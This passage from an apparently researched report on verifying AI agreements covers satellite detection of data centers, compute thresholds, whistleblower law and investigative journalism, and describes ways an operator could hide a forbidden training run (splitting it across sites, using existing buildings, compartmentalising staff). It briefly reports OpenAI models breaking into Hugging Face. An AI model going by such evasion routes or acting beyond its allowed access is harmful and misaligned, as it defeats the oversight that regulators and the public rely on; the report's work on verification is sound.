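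Colossus 1 also shows that a utility's records can understate a site's size. In May 2025 the Memphis utility said the site was receiving 150 MW, but Epoch AI puts its computing equipment at 278 MW from February of that year. Even if the equipment was running well below capacity, the grid supply would have been a poor guide to the site's size. The substations were a better guide. The utility had labeled one as 150 MW, and a third, visible in later images, was about the same size, which suggested another 150 MW. The utility's announcement confirmed that xAI had requested an additional 150 MW.

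### The 10-megawatt limit

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably reveal data centers above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. They base this on a data center classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which recognized every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed four smaller ones, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

The 10 MW figure comes from one small study and is only approximate. Those four were the only sites in the sample below 10 MW, and none was larger than 3.2 MW, so the true limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit depends on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

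The limit may also be too optimistic. Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside, so Epoch AI cannot apply its cooling model to it. Epoch AI does expect this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. Its directory also offers little evidence about detection near the limit, because the 96 sites listed average 157 MW. Searching a whole country for a data center is also harder than recognizing one in a picture.

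Small sites are hard to recognize because their cooling equipment is ordinary. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container and uses a type of air conditioner found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

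A utility would also have difficulty identifying secret AI training from its meter readings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories and paper mills also draw large amounts of power around the clock. A constant load of 10 MW would justify a closer look at a site, but most sites flagged this way would have nothing to do with secret AI training.

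### A month to the EU threshold

A site at the limit of visibility is large enough to matter. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and the training run achieves 40 percent of that speed:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The site would pass the EU's threshold in a month and reach the American states' threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days. Parshall's arithmetic gives roughly half these times because it implies that the chips run at about 80 percent of their rated speed.

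| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 150 MW | Large arrays of towers or chillers | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioners | 8 years | 79 years |

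The sites that are hardest to detect are therefore too slow to train a frontier model on their own. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could pass the EU threshold within a year, but at the recent pace of progress its model would be far behind the frontier by then. The most worrying sites have from several thousand to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Private clusters of kind (c) fall in this range, and we have the least evidence about how well sites of this size can be detected.

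Satellites have one advantage over an inspector who visits once a year. The building and its cooling equipment remain after a 29-day training run ends, so an image could still expose the site months later, though the operator would have the model by then.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the operator actively conceals the site, though they consider the upper end difficult. A state can also bar aircraft from flying over its territory. A flight like the one that exposed the Memphis turbines would not be possible over a closed military area.

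### Training spread over several sites

An operator might avoid the limit by dividing the chips among smaller buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Each would draw about 5 MW, and Clymer's sample has no sites in that range. Two such sites would equal the 10,000-chip cluster in the calculation above, and a state project of kind (d) would need 20.

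Companies working in the open have had little need to split a training run across sites. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projected that the largest training run two years later would need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and that a single planned Microsoft site would have twice that many. Epoch AI expected most companies to keep each run at one site, partly because links between sites add more points where a run can fail. That forecast does not apply to someone evading a ban, who might accept a slower and less reliable run in return for smaller buildings.

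The operator would then need more leases, grid connections and staff, any of which could give the project away. The sites would also have to exchange data throughout the run. Training requires much more traffic between chips than answering users' questions, so a telecommunications company that carried the traffic might notice it. But researchers are developing training methods that need less communication, and as these methods improve, the traffic will become harder to notice.

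Scher and Thiergart cite distributed training as another reason to track chips rather than buildings. When a run is split across more sites, the number of chips it needs stays about the same, but each building is smaller and harder to tell apart from other buildings.

### Local secrecy agreements

Some local officials learn of a planned data center early but have agreed not to discuss it. According to NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025), the industry says nondisclosure agreements stop competitors from learning about a company's strategy and planned projects too soon.

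These agreements mainly delay the first step of Epoch AI's procedure, which is finding a lead. They don't hide the chillers once a company has installed them, and the company may still have to file for public permits. An outsider who would have read about a project in a council's minutes may have to wait for an air permit application or for cleared land to show up in a satellite image. If a company can build the site in 131 days, this delay could use up most of the warning time.

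Nondisclosure agreements also make secrecy a weaker warning sign. If ordinary commercial data centers have them too, a developer's refusal to name its customer is weak evidence of a forbidden project.

### What Heim and Pilz doubt about satellite images

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing infrastructure, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a site has, what type they are and how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replies that analysts can still use images to verify construction independently and make broad estimates of capacity.

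The work at Colossus 2 supports the reply on power, since two groups came within about 20 percent of the company's figure by counting chillers, but Heim and Pilz are still largely right about chip type. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) assigns 79 MW of computing equipment to each of three buildings on one site. It estimates that the first, which opened in April 2024, holds about 40,000 H100-equivalents, and the third, which opened around June 2026, about 111,000. For a fifth building with the same power, planned for 2028, it projects about 400,000. An analyst who got the electrical power exactly right could still be wrong about the computing capacity by a factor of ten. Epoch AI narrows the range because it knows which chips Google was using at the time, but an analyst would not have that information for a site with an unknown owner.

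This also means the 10 MW limit corresponds to more computing power every year. With the chips projected for Google's fifth building, a 10 MW site would hold about 50,000 H100-equivalents and could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. Google makes those chips for itself, so a smuggler is unlikely to get them, but other manufacturers' chips are improving too.

A building can also be finished without being in use. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) describes two buildings in Texas that looked complete on March 24, 2026. Epoch AI suspected they were not fully running, partly because few cars were parked outside. A month later, a statement from Oracle suggested that only the first two buildings at the site were operating.

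Thermal images are a better test than parked cars of whether a data center is running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50 MW unit with a reported startup date of October 2025. The rooftop cooling equipment was all in place but cold, so the company concluded that the unit was not yet running. DataCentreNews UK reports that a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 meters, and that its operator, SatVu, says a future fleet could photograph a site up to 20 times a day. Both companies sell this kind of monitoring, and neither example tests how well it would find a hidden site. Heat also doesn't distinguish AI training from other computing, such as cryptocurrency mining, which gives off plenty of heat too.

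### A building and not its user

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all the computing power at Colossus 1, a site with 276,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had built for its own models. Epoch AI found no major change at the site between February and mid-June, apart from some new solar panels. The change of user became public only because the companies announced it. For Google's Omaha site, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative.

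Satellite images are therefore almost useless for detecting kind (a), a known company with an unannounced model, because the building looks the same whichever model is running inside. They are equally unhelpful for detecting kind (b), unreported training on rented chips, because they don't show who is renting the chips.

These methods are most useful against a state project of kind (d) that needs a new site, because 100,000 chips require cooling equipment that is hard to hide. A government that already has large data centers can avoid building one by moving a secret training run into a site believed to serve ordinary customers. The chillers, substations and heat would look the same as before.

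## Employees and confidants who speak up

A secret training run in an existing data center may be invisible from above, but the engineers there still have to know what to run. Insiders can reveal things that no permit or invoice contains, such as what a model can do and who decided to hide it. Whether they expose the project depends on whom they tell. At the Karolinska Institute, a medical university in Stockholm, four doctors reported a dangerous experiment to their own institution, which acted only after a television documentary about the case.

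### Four doctors at the Karolinska Institute

In 2008 the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini began replacing diseased sections of the windpipe with substitutes treated with the patient's own stem cells. He had operated on around twenty people by 2015, according to *Philosophy of Science Can Prevent Manslaughter*, an article on the scandal. In 2009 an outsider, the Belgian surgeon Pierre Delaere, argued in *The Lancet* that nobody had ever observed so much tissue regenerating without a blood supply. Delaere had only the published paper to work from, so he could call the result implausible but could not say how the patients were doing.

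The Karolinska hired Macchiarini the following year. Between June 2011 and August 2012 he implanted plastic windpipes in three patients at its university hospital. Two had died by early 2014, and the third died in 2017 after years of further treatment. Four doctors at the hospital, Matthias Corbascio, Thomas Fux, Karl-Henrik Grinnemo and Oscar Simonson, compared the medical records with Macchiarini's papers and found that the papers described working airways in patients whose records showed severe complications.

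| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2014 | The four doctors file a complaint with the institute |
| May 2015 | Bengt Gerdin, an outside investigator hired by the institute, finds scientific misconduct |
| August 2015 | The institute's head, Anders Hamsten, overrules Gerdin and clears Macchiarini |
| January 2016 | Swedish public television broadcasts a documentary about the operations |
| February 2016 | Hamsten resigns |
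| March 2016 | The institute dismisses Macchiarini |
| June 2018 | The institute finds misconduct by Macchiarini and six co-authors, including Grinnemo |
| June 2023 | An appeals court sentences Macchiarini to two and a half years in prison |

The doctors filed their complaint 38 months after the first plastic implant, and the documentary appeared 17 months later. Throughout those 17 months the institute had the doctors' comparison, and for the last eight it also had Gerdin's report. The film added the case of a patient in Russia whose life had not been in danger before the operation, but the institute could have acted on the Stockholm cases without it. Unlike the filmmakers, the institute had recruited Macchiarini and celebrated his work, so a finding against him was also a finding against its own judgment.

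Speaking up brought the doctors threats of dismissal and a police complaint over their reading of patients' records. The complaint led to no charges. The 2018 finding against Grinnemo is harder to judge because he had co-authored one of the papers. The insiders who know most about a project have often worked on it, and they may incriminate themselves by reporting it.

Correcting the scientific record took even longer. In March 2017, Sjöqvist, Jungebluth and colleagues (2017), in *Retraction*, withdrew a study of transplants in rats after an investigation that the institute had commissioned. *The Lancet* did not retract the original 2008 paper until 2023. Sweden's misconduct board had found that the paper falsely described a graft as having normal appearance and mechanical properties after four months, according to *Retraction* (2024), a notice from another journal that had relied on the paper.

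### How often employees expose corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines 216 cases of alleged fraud from 1996 to 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. It uses press reports and court records to identify who first exposed each case. Employees exposed 17 percent, the media 13 percent, industry regulators 13 percent, auditors 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission only 7 percent.

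American law gives people who report fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers, and such fraud is common in health care. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14 percent elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, but a gap that wide suggests that rewards encourage employees to come forward. Speaking up often damaged employees' careers. Of those whose names became known, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

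All 216 frauds came out, so we can't tell from these shares how many stay hidden. The same three economists studied this in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), using the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. Its clients had to find new auditors, and investors and reporters looked at them with unusual suspicion. If these companies had been no more dishonest than others, the additional frauds found among them indicate how many normally go undetected. The economists estimate that only a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. The true share may be even lower, because the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds.

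Multiplying the two results implies that employees expose around 6 percent of large corporate frauds (a third of 17 percent). This estimate is rough because the samples differ and some stories credited to the media must have begun with an employee's tip.

Surveys of fraud examiners are more encouraging. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asked its members to describe the largest case they had recently investigated, and its 2024 report covers 1,921 cases from 138 countries. Tips uncovered 43 percent of them, more than three times as many as the next method, and just over half of the tips came from employees. The typical fraud had lasted 12 months. But most of these cases involved people stealing from their employer, so the employer wanted to hear about them. An engineer who reports a hidden AI project is usually reporting the employer itself, so the 17 percent figure is a better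 guide than the 43 percent.

### A formula for keeping a secret

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a way to estimate how long a group can keep a secret. Each insider has the same small chance p of revealing it in any given year, on purpose or by accident, and a single leak is enough to expose it. With N insiders and t years, the average number of leaks is N × p × t. If people leak independently of one another, the chance of no leak at all is exp(−N × p × t), so

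chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−N × p × t)

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee study (in which American health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated) and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The lowest estimate is 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four leaks a year for every million insiders. In the FBI case, at most about 500 people knew, and the secret lasted around six years. If it had a 50% chance of coming out by then, p was ln 2 ÷ (500 × 6), or 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 56 times the lowest estimate.

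| Insiders | Low p, 1 year | Low p, 5 years | High p, 1 year | High p, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.02% | 0.12% | 1.4% | 6.7% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 11% | 44% |
| 5,000 | 2.0% | 9.7% | 68% | over 99% |

For a five-month training run with 500 insiders, the chance of exposure before it ends is less than 0.1 percent at the low rate and about 5 percent at the high rate. Both figures are consistent with the He Jiankui case, in which about sixty people knew or suspected that he was editing babies and none said so publicly.

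Critics soon found errors in the mathematics. In the original paper, the chance that a secret had come out could fall as time passed and insiders died, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed two equations and noted that the conclusions stand where the number of insiders stays constant. Another problem remains in the version that Grimes reused in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. That version replaces N × p with 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which can never exceed 1, so even a secret shared by a billion people would have at most a 63 percent chance of coming out within a year. The replacement makes a negligible difference at the low rate. For 5,000 insiders at the high rate, it gives a 50 percent chance in the first year, while using N × p would give 68 percent.

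The choice of cases matters more than the algebra. All three secrets came out, so p is probably too high for secrets in general. If two-thirds of secrets stay hidden, as with corporate fraud, the true rate might be about a third of the estimate. But Grimes also counted all of the National Security Agency's roughly 30,000 staff as insiders to PRISM, although most can't have known about it, and this biases p downward. Nobody knows which error is larger, and both may be smaller than the 56-fold gap between the cases.

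Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking center, gives some idea of which end of the range is more realistic. Nearly 9,000 people worked there in early 1945, yet the British public learned of its main achievement only in 1974. A secret of that size had about a one in three chance of lasting those 29 years at the low rate, and practically none at the high rate. Many of the staff knew only their own small part, though, so the real N was lower. A Soviet agent on the staff also leaked the secret to Moscow during the war. A foreign government may likewise learn of a hidden AI project long before the public does.

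The Karolinska case contradicts the assumption that one leak is enough. Four insiders revealed what they knew in writing, but the public learned of it much later. The formula gives the chance that somebody talks, and the chance that the listener acts must be estimated separately.

### How many people know about a training run

Published papers give a rough idea of N. Meta's paper on Llama 3 names more than 500 contributors, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on V3 names about 200. These lists include people who prepared data or tested the finished model, and a secret project might do without some of them. The lists also leave out most of the technicians, suppliers and managers who would notice a large training run. If AI systems take over more of the engineering, N will shrink.

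Employees may know about a training run without knowing that it breaks a rule. When a company trains above a legal threshold on rented chips and doesn't report it, kind (b), hundreds of engineers may know how large the run is, but perhaps only a dozen managers and lawyers know that the company never sent the notice. An engineer who assumes that the lawyers sent it has nothing to report. A group with smuggled chips, kind (c), might employ fewer than a hundred people, and those who know where the chips came from could face prosecution themselves.

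An organization can also divide the work so that each team sees only its own part. Since the formula depends only on N × p, cutting the number of people who understand the whole project from 500 to 50 protects the secret as much as making each of the 500 a tenth as likely to leak it. But dividing the work slows research, because people who can't discuss a failed run with other teams take longer to fix it. A state project, kind (d), might accept slower research and add security vetting and prison sentences for leaks.

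Pay and contracts mostly affect p. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that overly broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Equity discourages disclosure even when the company can't take it back, because a scandal would reduce its value.

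Even so, staff at the leading companies talk far more than Grimes's low rate implies. Mills's article on unreleased models drew on more than two dozen sources at Anthropic and OpenAI. If the two companies had 20,000 employees between them and the sources all spoke within a year, that would be more than one leak per thousand people, about 300 times the low rate. These employees worked for companies known to be building AI, and many may have seen little legal risk in talking. Leaks are therefore a good way to learn that a known company has an unannounced model, kind (a), but staff at a military laboratory may not talk as often.

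Not every public warning reveals a project. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that lawmakers in Washington responded within days by calling for new rules. The speaker of New York's City Council asked him to testify at a hearing, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). His warning was about the direction of an industry whose main projects were already public. Someone searching for hidden projects needs a more specific statement, with a place, date or model name that others can check.

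Researchers who design AI treaties disagree about how much to expect from insiders. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programs and staff interviews as likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues count them among six separate ways to verify an agreement and consider them nearly ready to use. But they call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Baker and colleagues' view fits the evidence better, because estimates of p differ by a factor of 56 even among secrets that came out.

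Insiders are hardest to replace as a source of evidence when the forbidden activity is research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes enforcing a limit on training by tracking chips, but it relies on interviews and whistleblowers, among other means, for a ban on certain research. A team working on a better training method may need few chips and no new building, so its members could be the only people in a position to reveal the work.

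### What whistleblower law covers

A law that protects only people who report violations would do little to protect an employee who discloses a dangerous project of kind (a), because such projects are often legal.

| Law | Who has protection | Does it cover danger without a violation? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of large developers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic | In force since January 2026 |
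| New York's labor law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Yes, if the danger to public health or safety is substantial and specific | In force |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, former workers and contractors | Partly, if the conduct defeats the purpose of the AI Act | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees in the AI industry | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Bill in the US Congress |

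SB 53 protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who runs the cluster may not qualify. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, a report of danger is protected only if the danger meets the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. An employee who had foreseen that OpenAI's models would break into Hugging Face would have had to argue that something much worse could follow. SB 53 also protects covered employees who report a breach of the law itself, regardless of the damage. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give the person who reported monthly updates on their response.

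The European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool in November 2025 that lets people report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously and in any official EU language. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches from retaliation. An employee needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and falls under the rules. Lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act applies to unreleased models, but an employee who mistakenly believes in good faith that it does could still be protected. An engineer in San Francisco can also use the tool, but European law will be of little help if an American employer fires them.

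The United States has no equivalent federal law. The statute that protects reports of "substantial and specific" dangers covers only government employees, while private-sector protections mostly depend on particular kinds of wrongdoing. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the broader standard to AI companies and stop them from forcing such disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, with contractors added, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. It was still a proposal when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about it that August.

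SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to reporters. The EU directive protects going public only under certain conditions, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. Yet the press forced the Karolinska to act, and employees of the blood-testing company Theranos also turned to a reporter. Sweden's constitution goes further than either law by forbidding public bodies to search for a journalist's source.

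### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

By October 1, 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group that OpenAI had asked to examine it.

OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. It told Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations of its policies, but it gave no specifics. In a public statement on October 9, it denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company reportedly suspected them of passing details of model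 designs to an outside expert. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. The arrest gave the company reason to worry about secrecy, but it is not evidence against the three.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking anything, including being the source of a September article in The Information about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, reports that Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. It also reports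 that Wang, who had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. People use that setting both to hide leaks and for ordinary privacy, and outsiders can't tell which was the case here because the setting deletes the messages that could have settled the question.

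The three might have had little legal protection even if their account is entirely correct. They describe ordinary work with outside experts, not a report to an authority, and SB 53 does not name METR or Redwood Research as a recipient. Twenty House Democrats nevertheless called them "apparent whistleblowers" in an October 29 letter, and asked OpenAI to promise not to fire employees who share safety information and to say whether it had fired anyone else for raising concerns.

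According to the same letter, two employees told OpenAI executives months before the Hugging Face hack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this account from The New York Times and complained that OpenAI had left it out of its reply to an earlier inquiry. If the account is accurate, the insiders spoke up before the harm and the people they told chose not to act, much as at the Karolinska.

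Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The warning to the executives is a partial counterexample, since it became public without OpenAI's consent, but only after the hack.

The dismissals may make such disclosures rarer. Korbak and colleagues write that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak, though nobody has measured this and the three have an interest in the claim. The effect is plausible whichever side is right, because remaining employees have learned that contact with an outside safety group can lead to a search of their phones and an abrupt dismissal without a written reason. In Grimes's formula, people leak independently, but an event like this lowers p for everyone at once. It could also raise p for some people, who might conclude that reporting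 internally is useless and go to a journalist anonymously.

From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports received from employees covered by SB 53, with identifying details removed. A low number of reports will be difficult to interpret, because employees stay silent both when they have seen nothing wrong and when they are afraid to report what they have seen.

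## What investigative reporters have uncovered

An employee who no longer trusts internal channels can go to a reporter. A single tip is rarely enough to publish, so the reporter looks for other people and documents that confirm it, and withholds the names of sources who would suffer for talking. The reporter also questions the organization and its regulators, who know that readers will learn what they answered or that they refused. In two medical cases, people in authority had reason to act long before reporters started asking questions, but did little until then.

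### Theranos and the pathologist who doubted it

Elizabeth Holmes founded the blood-testing company Theranos in 2003. She promised to run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger prick. The company began selling tests to the public in late 2013, and investors eventually valued it at $9 billion. The Wall Street Journal's *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology* (Carreyrou, 2015) revealed that the company's own machine, the Edison, handled only a small fraction of the tests it sold. The story came out on October 15, 2015, twelve years after Holmes founded the company and about two years after it began selling tests.

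Theranos could keep this quiet partly because of a gap in the rules. A company needs the FDA's approval before it sells testing instruments to laboratories, but Theranos used the Edison only in its own. California's rules on release reports have a similar gap for AI developers that keep a model in-house.

A second check did apply. Several times a year, accredited organizations send each laboratory samples, which it must test the same way it tests patients' samples. In early 2014, Theranos employees ran some of these samples on both the Edison and ordinary commercial machines, and got different results for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and prostate cancer. Former employees told Carreyrou that the company's president, Sunny Balwani, then ordered them to use only the commercial machines for the check, although the laboratory was still using the Edison for patients' samples.

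In March 2014 an employee used a false name to describe this to New York State's public health laboratory. An official there replied that it sounded like cheating. The state received a formal complaint in April and forwarded it to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees laboratories. The complaint became public 18 months later, when Carreyrou reported it.

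Carreyrou's own investigation began with a tip from an outsider. Adam Clapper, a pathologist in Missouri, read a profile of Holmes in The New Yorker and wrote on his blog in December 2014 that he was skeptical. He then called Carreyrou, who had interviewed him for an earlier series on Medicare fraud. Carreyrou is almost certain he would have done nothing without that call, according to Dark Daily, a news site for medical laboratories. Clapper could not see what happened in the laboratory, and neither could Pierre Delaere, who doubted Macchiarini's windpipes.

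Former employees helped Carreyrou investigate Theranos. He has called Adam Rosendorff, who had directed the company's laboratory, his "first and most important source," Dark Daily reports. Carreyrou used an alias for Rosendorff until Rosendorff testified at Holmes's trial in 2021. Carreyrou also called and visited doctors' offices around Phoenix to ask about odd test results. Vesely's *Don't believe the hype* recounts that Carreyrou found one doctor through a negative Yelp review, and through her a patient whose abnormal result had led to four hours in an emergency department, two MRI scans and $3,000 in costs. New blood tests came back normal.

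A former senior employee told Carreyrou that in December 2014 Theranos was doing 15 tests on the Edison, about 60 on commercial machines using diluted samples, and about 130 on commercial machines using blood from a vein. A week after publication, Theranos replied that it had been doing more than 80 tests by finger-stick, nearly all with "proprietary technologies," according to *How Theranos Misled Me* (Parloff, 2015). The employee's first two groups total 75, so the two sides may have disagreed less about the number of finger-stick tests than about whether diluting a sample for another company's machine counts as proprietary technology.

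The FDA began inspecting Theranos before the Wall Street Journal published its story, visiting two facilities between August 25 and September 16, 2015, according to Dark Daily. In September a former employee complained to CMS that the laboratory had kept using faulty devices on patients, according to Reuters' *U.S. health regulators probe Theranos complaints* (2015). Erika Cheung, another former employee, testified that she spoke to a Journal reporter in 2015 and to federal regulators around the same time, according to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*. CMS finished its on-site inspection on November 20 and told the company in January that the failings put patients in immediate jeopardy (CMS, 2016). Cheung's complaint led to an investigation that ended with a two-year ban on Holmes running a laboratory company, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021), and Theranos had to withdraw or correct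 tens of thousands of results.

It is unclear how much of this Carreyrou caused. The CMS visit was partly a routine recertification, so inspectors might have come anyway. Holmes's lawyers accused him of prodding sources to contact regulators. If he did, his reporting helped start an official investigation before the Journal published any of it.

### A herpes vaccine tested on St. Kitts

Between April and August 2016, William Halford, a herpes researcher at Southern Illinois University, tested an experimental live-virus vaccine on 20 people on the Caribbean island of St. Kitts. In August 2017, two months after Halford died of cancer, KFF Health News' *Offshore Human Testing Of Herpes Vaccine Stokes Debate Over U.S. Safety Rules* revealed that no ethics board had reviewed the trial.

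The trial was hardly a secret by then. The university learned of it on October 13, 2016, and four days later Halford's company, Rational Vaccines, announced "stunning" results in a press release, according to Caribbean News Service. Halford told a local newspaper that month that he wanted to avoid excessive regulation by going abroad. Reviewers at a scientific journal had objected to the lack of an ethics board when they read his manuscript. Reason's *Vaccines, Peter Thiel and the Fine Art of the Journalistic Hatchet Job*, a hostile response to the exposé, argued that all the information had been available for a year.

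The KFF Health News reporter Marisa Taylor did not explain in her first story how she came across the trial. Her most likely lead was a pledge by the investor Peter Thiel's firm to back Rational Vaccines. According to Illinois Times, the pledge brought the company national attention before Halford's death in June. Taylor's newsroom was questioning the university by July.

Taylor mostly connected facts that were already public. The university said the trial was a private company's business, but it shared in the vaccine's patents and had promised the federal government that an ethics board would review all its research on people. Together, these facts suggested a broken promise, as Google's pledges did when it released a model without its report. Taylor also found people the university had not spoken to. Five of the 20 participants spoke anonymously for KFF Health News' *Desperate Quest For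 Herpes Cure Launched Rogue Trial* because they did not want others to know they had herpes, and most also feared retaliation from the company.

Reporting on the open trial then uncovered a hidden one. In November 2017, KFF Health News' *Years Before Heading Offshore, Herpes Researcher Experimented On People In U.S* described how Halford, who was not a physician, had injected at least eight patients in two Illinois hotels in 2013. The article drew on emails from seven participants and an interview with one. A federal official later put the number at 15 or more people between 2011 and 2014, so the trial had stayed secret for at least four years and perhaps six. No regulator, registry or colleague had exposed it, and it might never have come out without the interest in the St. Kitts trial.

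The authorities responded weakly. The university had known about the St. Kitts trial for about ten months without raising it with Halford. It opened an inquiry more than a month after reporters began asking questions, according to KFF Health News' *Unregulated Herpes Experiments Expose ‘Black Hole’ Of Accountability*, and found "serious noncompliance." The government of St. Kitts and Nevis said nobody had approached its health officials about the trial, Scientific American reports, and promised an investigation, but the findings never became public. In April 2018, KFF Health News' *FDA Launches Criminal Investigation Into Unauthorized Herpes Vaccine Research* reported that the FDA had opened a criminal investigation, which led to no charges. In September 2022, the federal office that protects research subjects told the university it would face no sanctions.

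That office had two compliance staff in 2017, down from six in 2008. It issued more than 100 public findings in 2002 and one in 2017. A reporter can get an office like this to ask for an explanation, but the office doesn't have the staff to investigate.

### Unannounced AI models in the press

Fortune discovered Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 through files rather than a source. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that Anthropic's publishing software made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Anyone who knew how to query the system could retrieve unpublished drafts without logging in. Quartz credits Nolan with finding the files, but she writes that two security researchers located the material separately. Fortune asked one of them, Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, to assess it.

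The files included a draft announcement with headings and a publication date. In it, Anthropic named the model, described it as the most powerful it had developed and warned of serious cybersecurity risks. When Fortune contacted Anthropic on March 26, the company closed the data store and blamed "human error." Nolan reported that evening that the company had also confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers and considered it a "step change."

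The draft said that training was complete but gave no date, so outsiders can't calculate how long after training the story appeared. The closest available measure is the 30 days between first internal use and the story. Fortune's story appeared about 12 days before the system card, so it brought the news forward by that much if the leak didn't change Anthropic's schedule.

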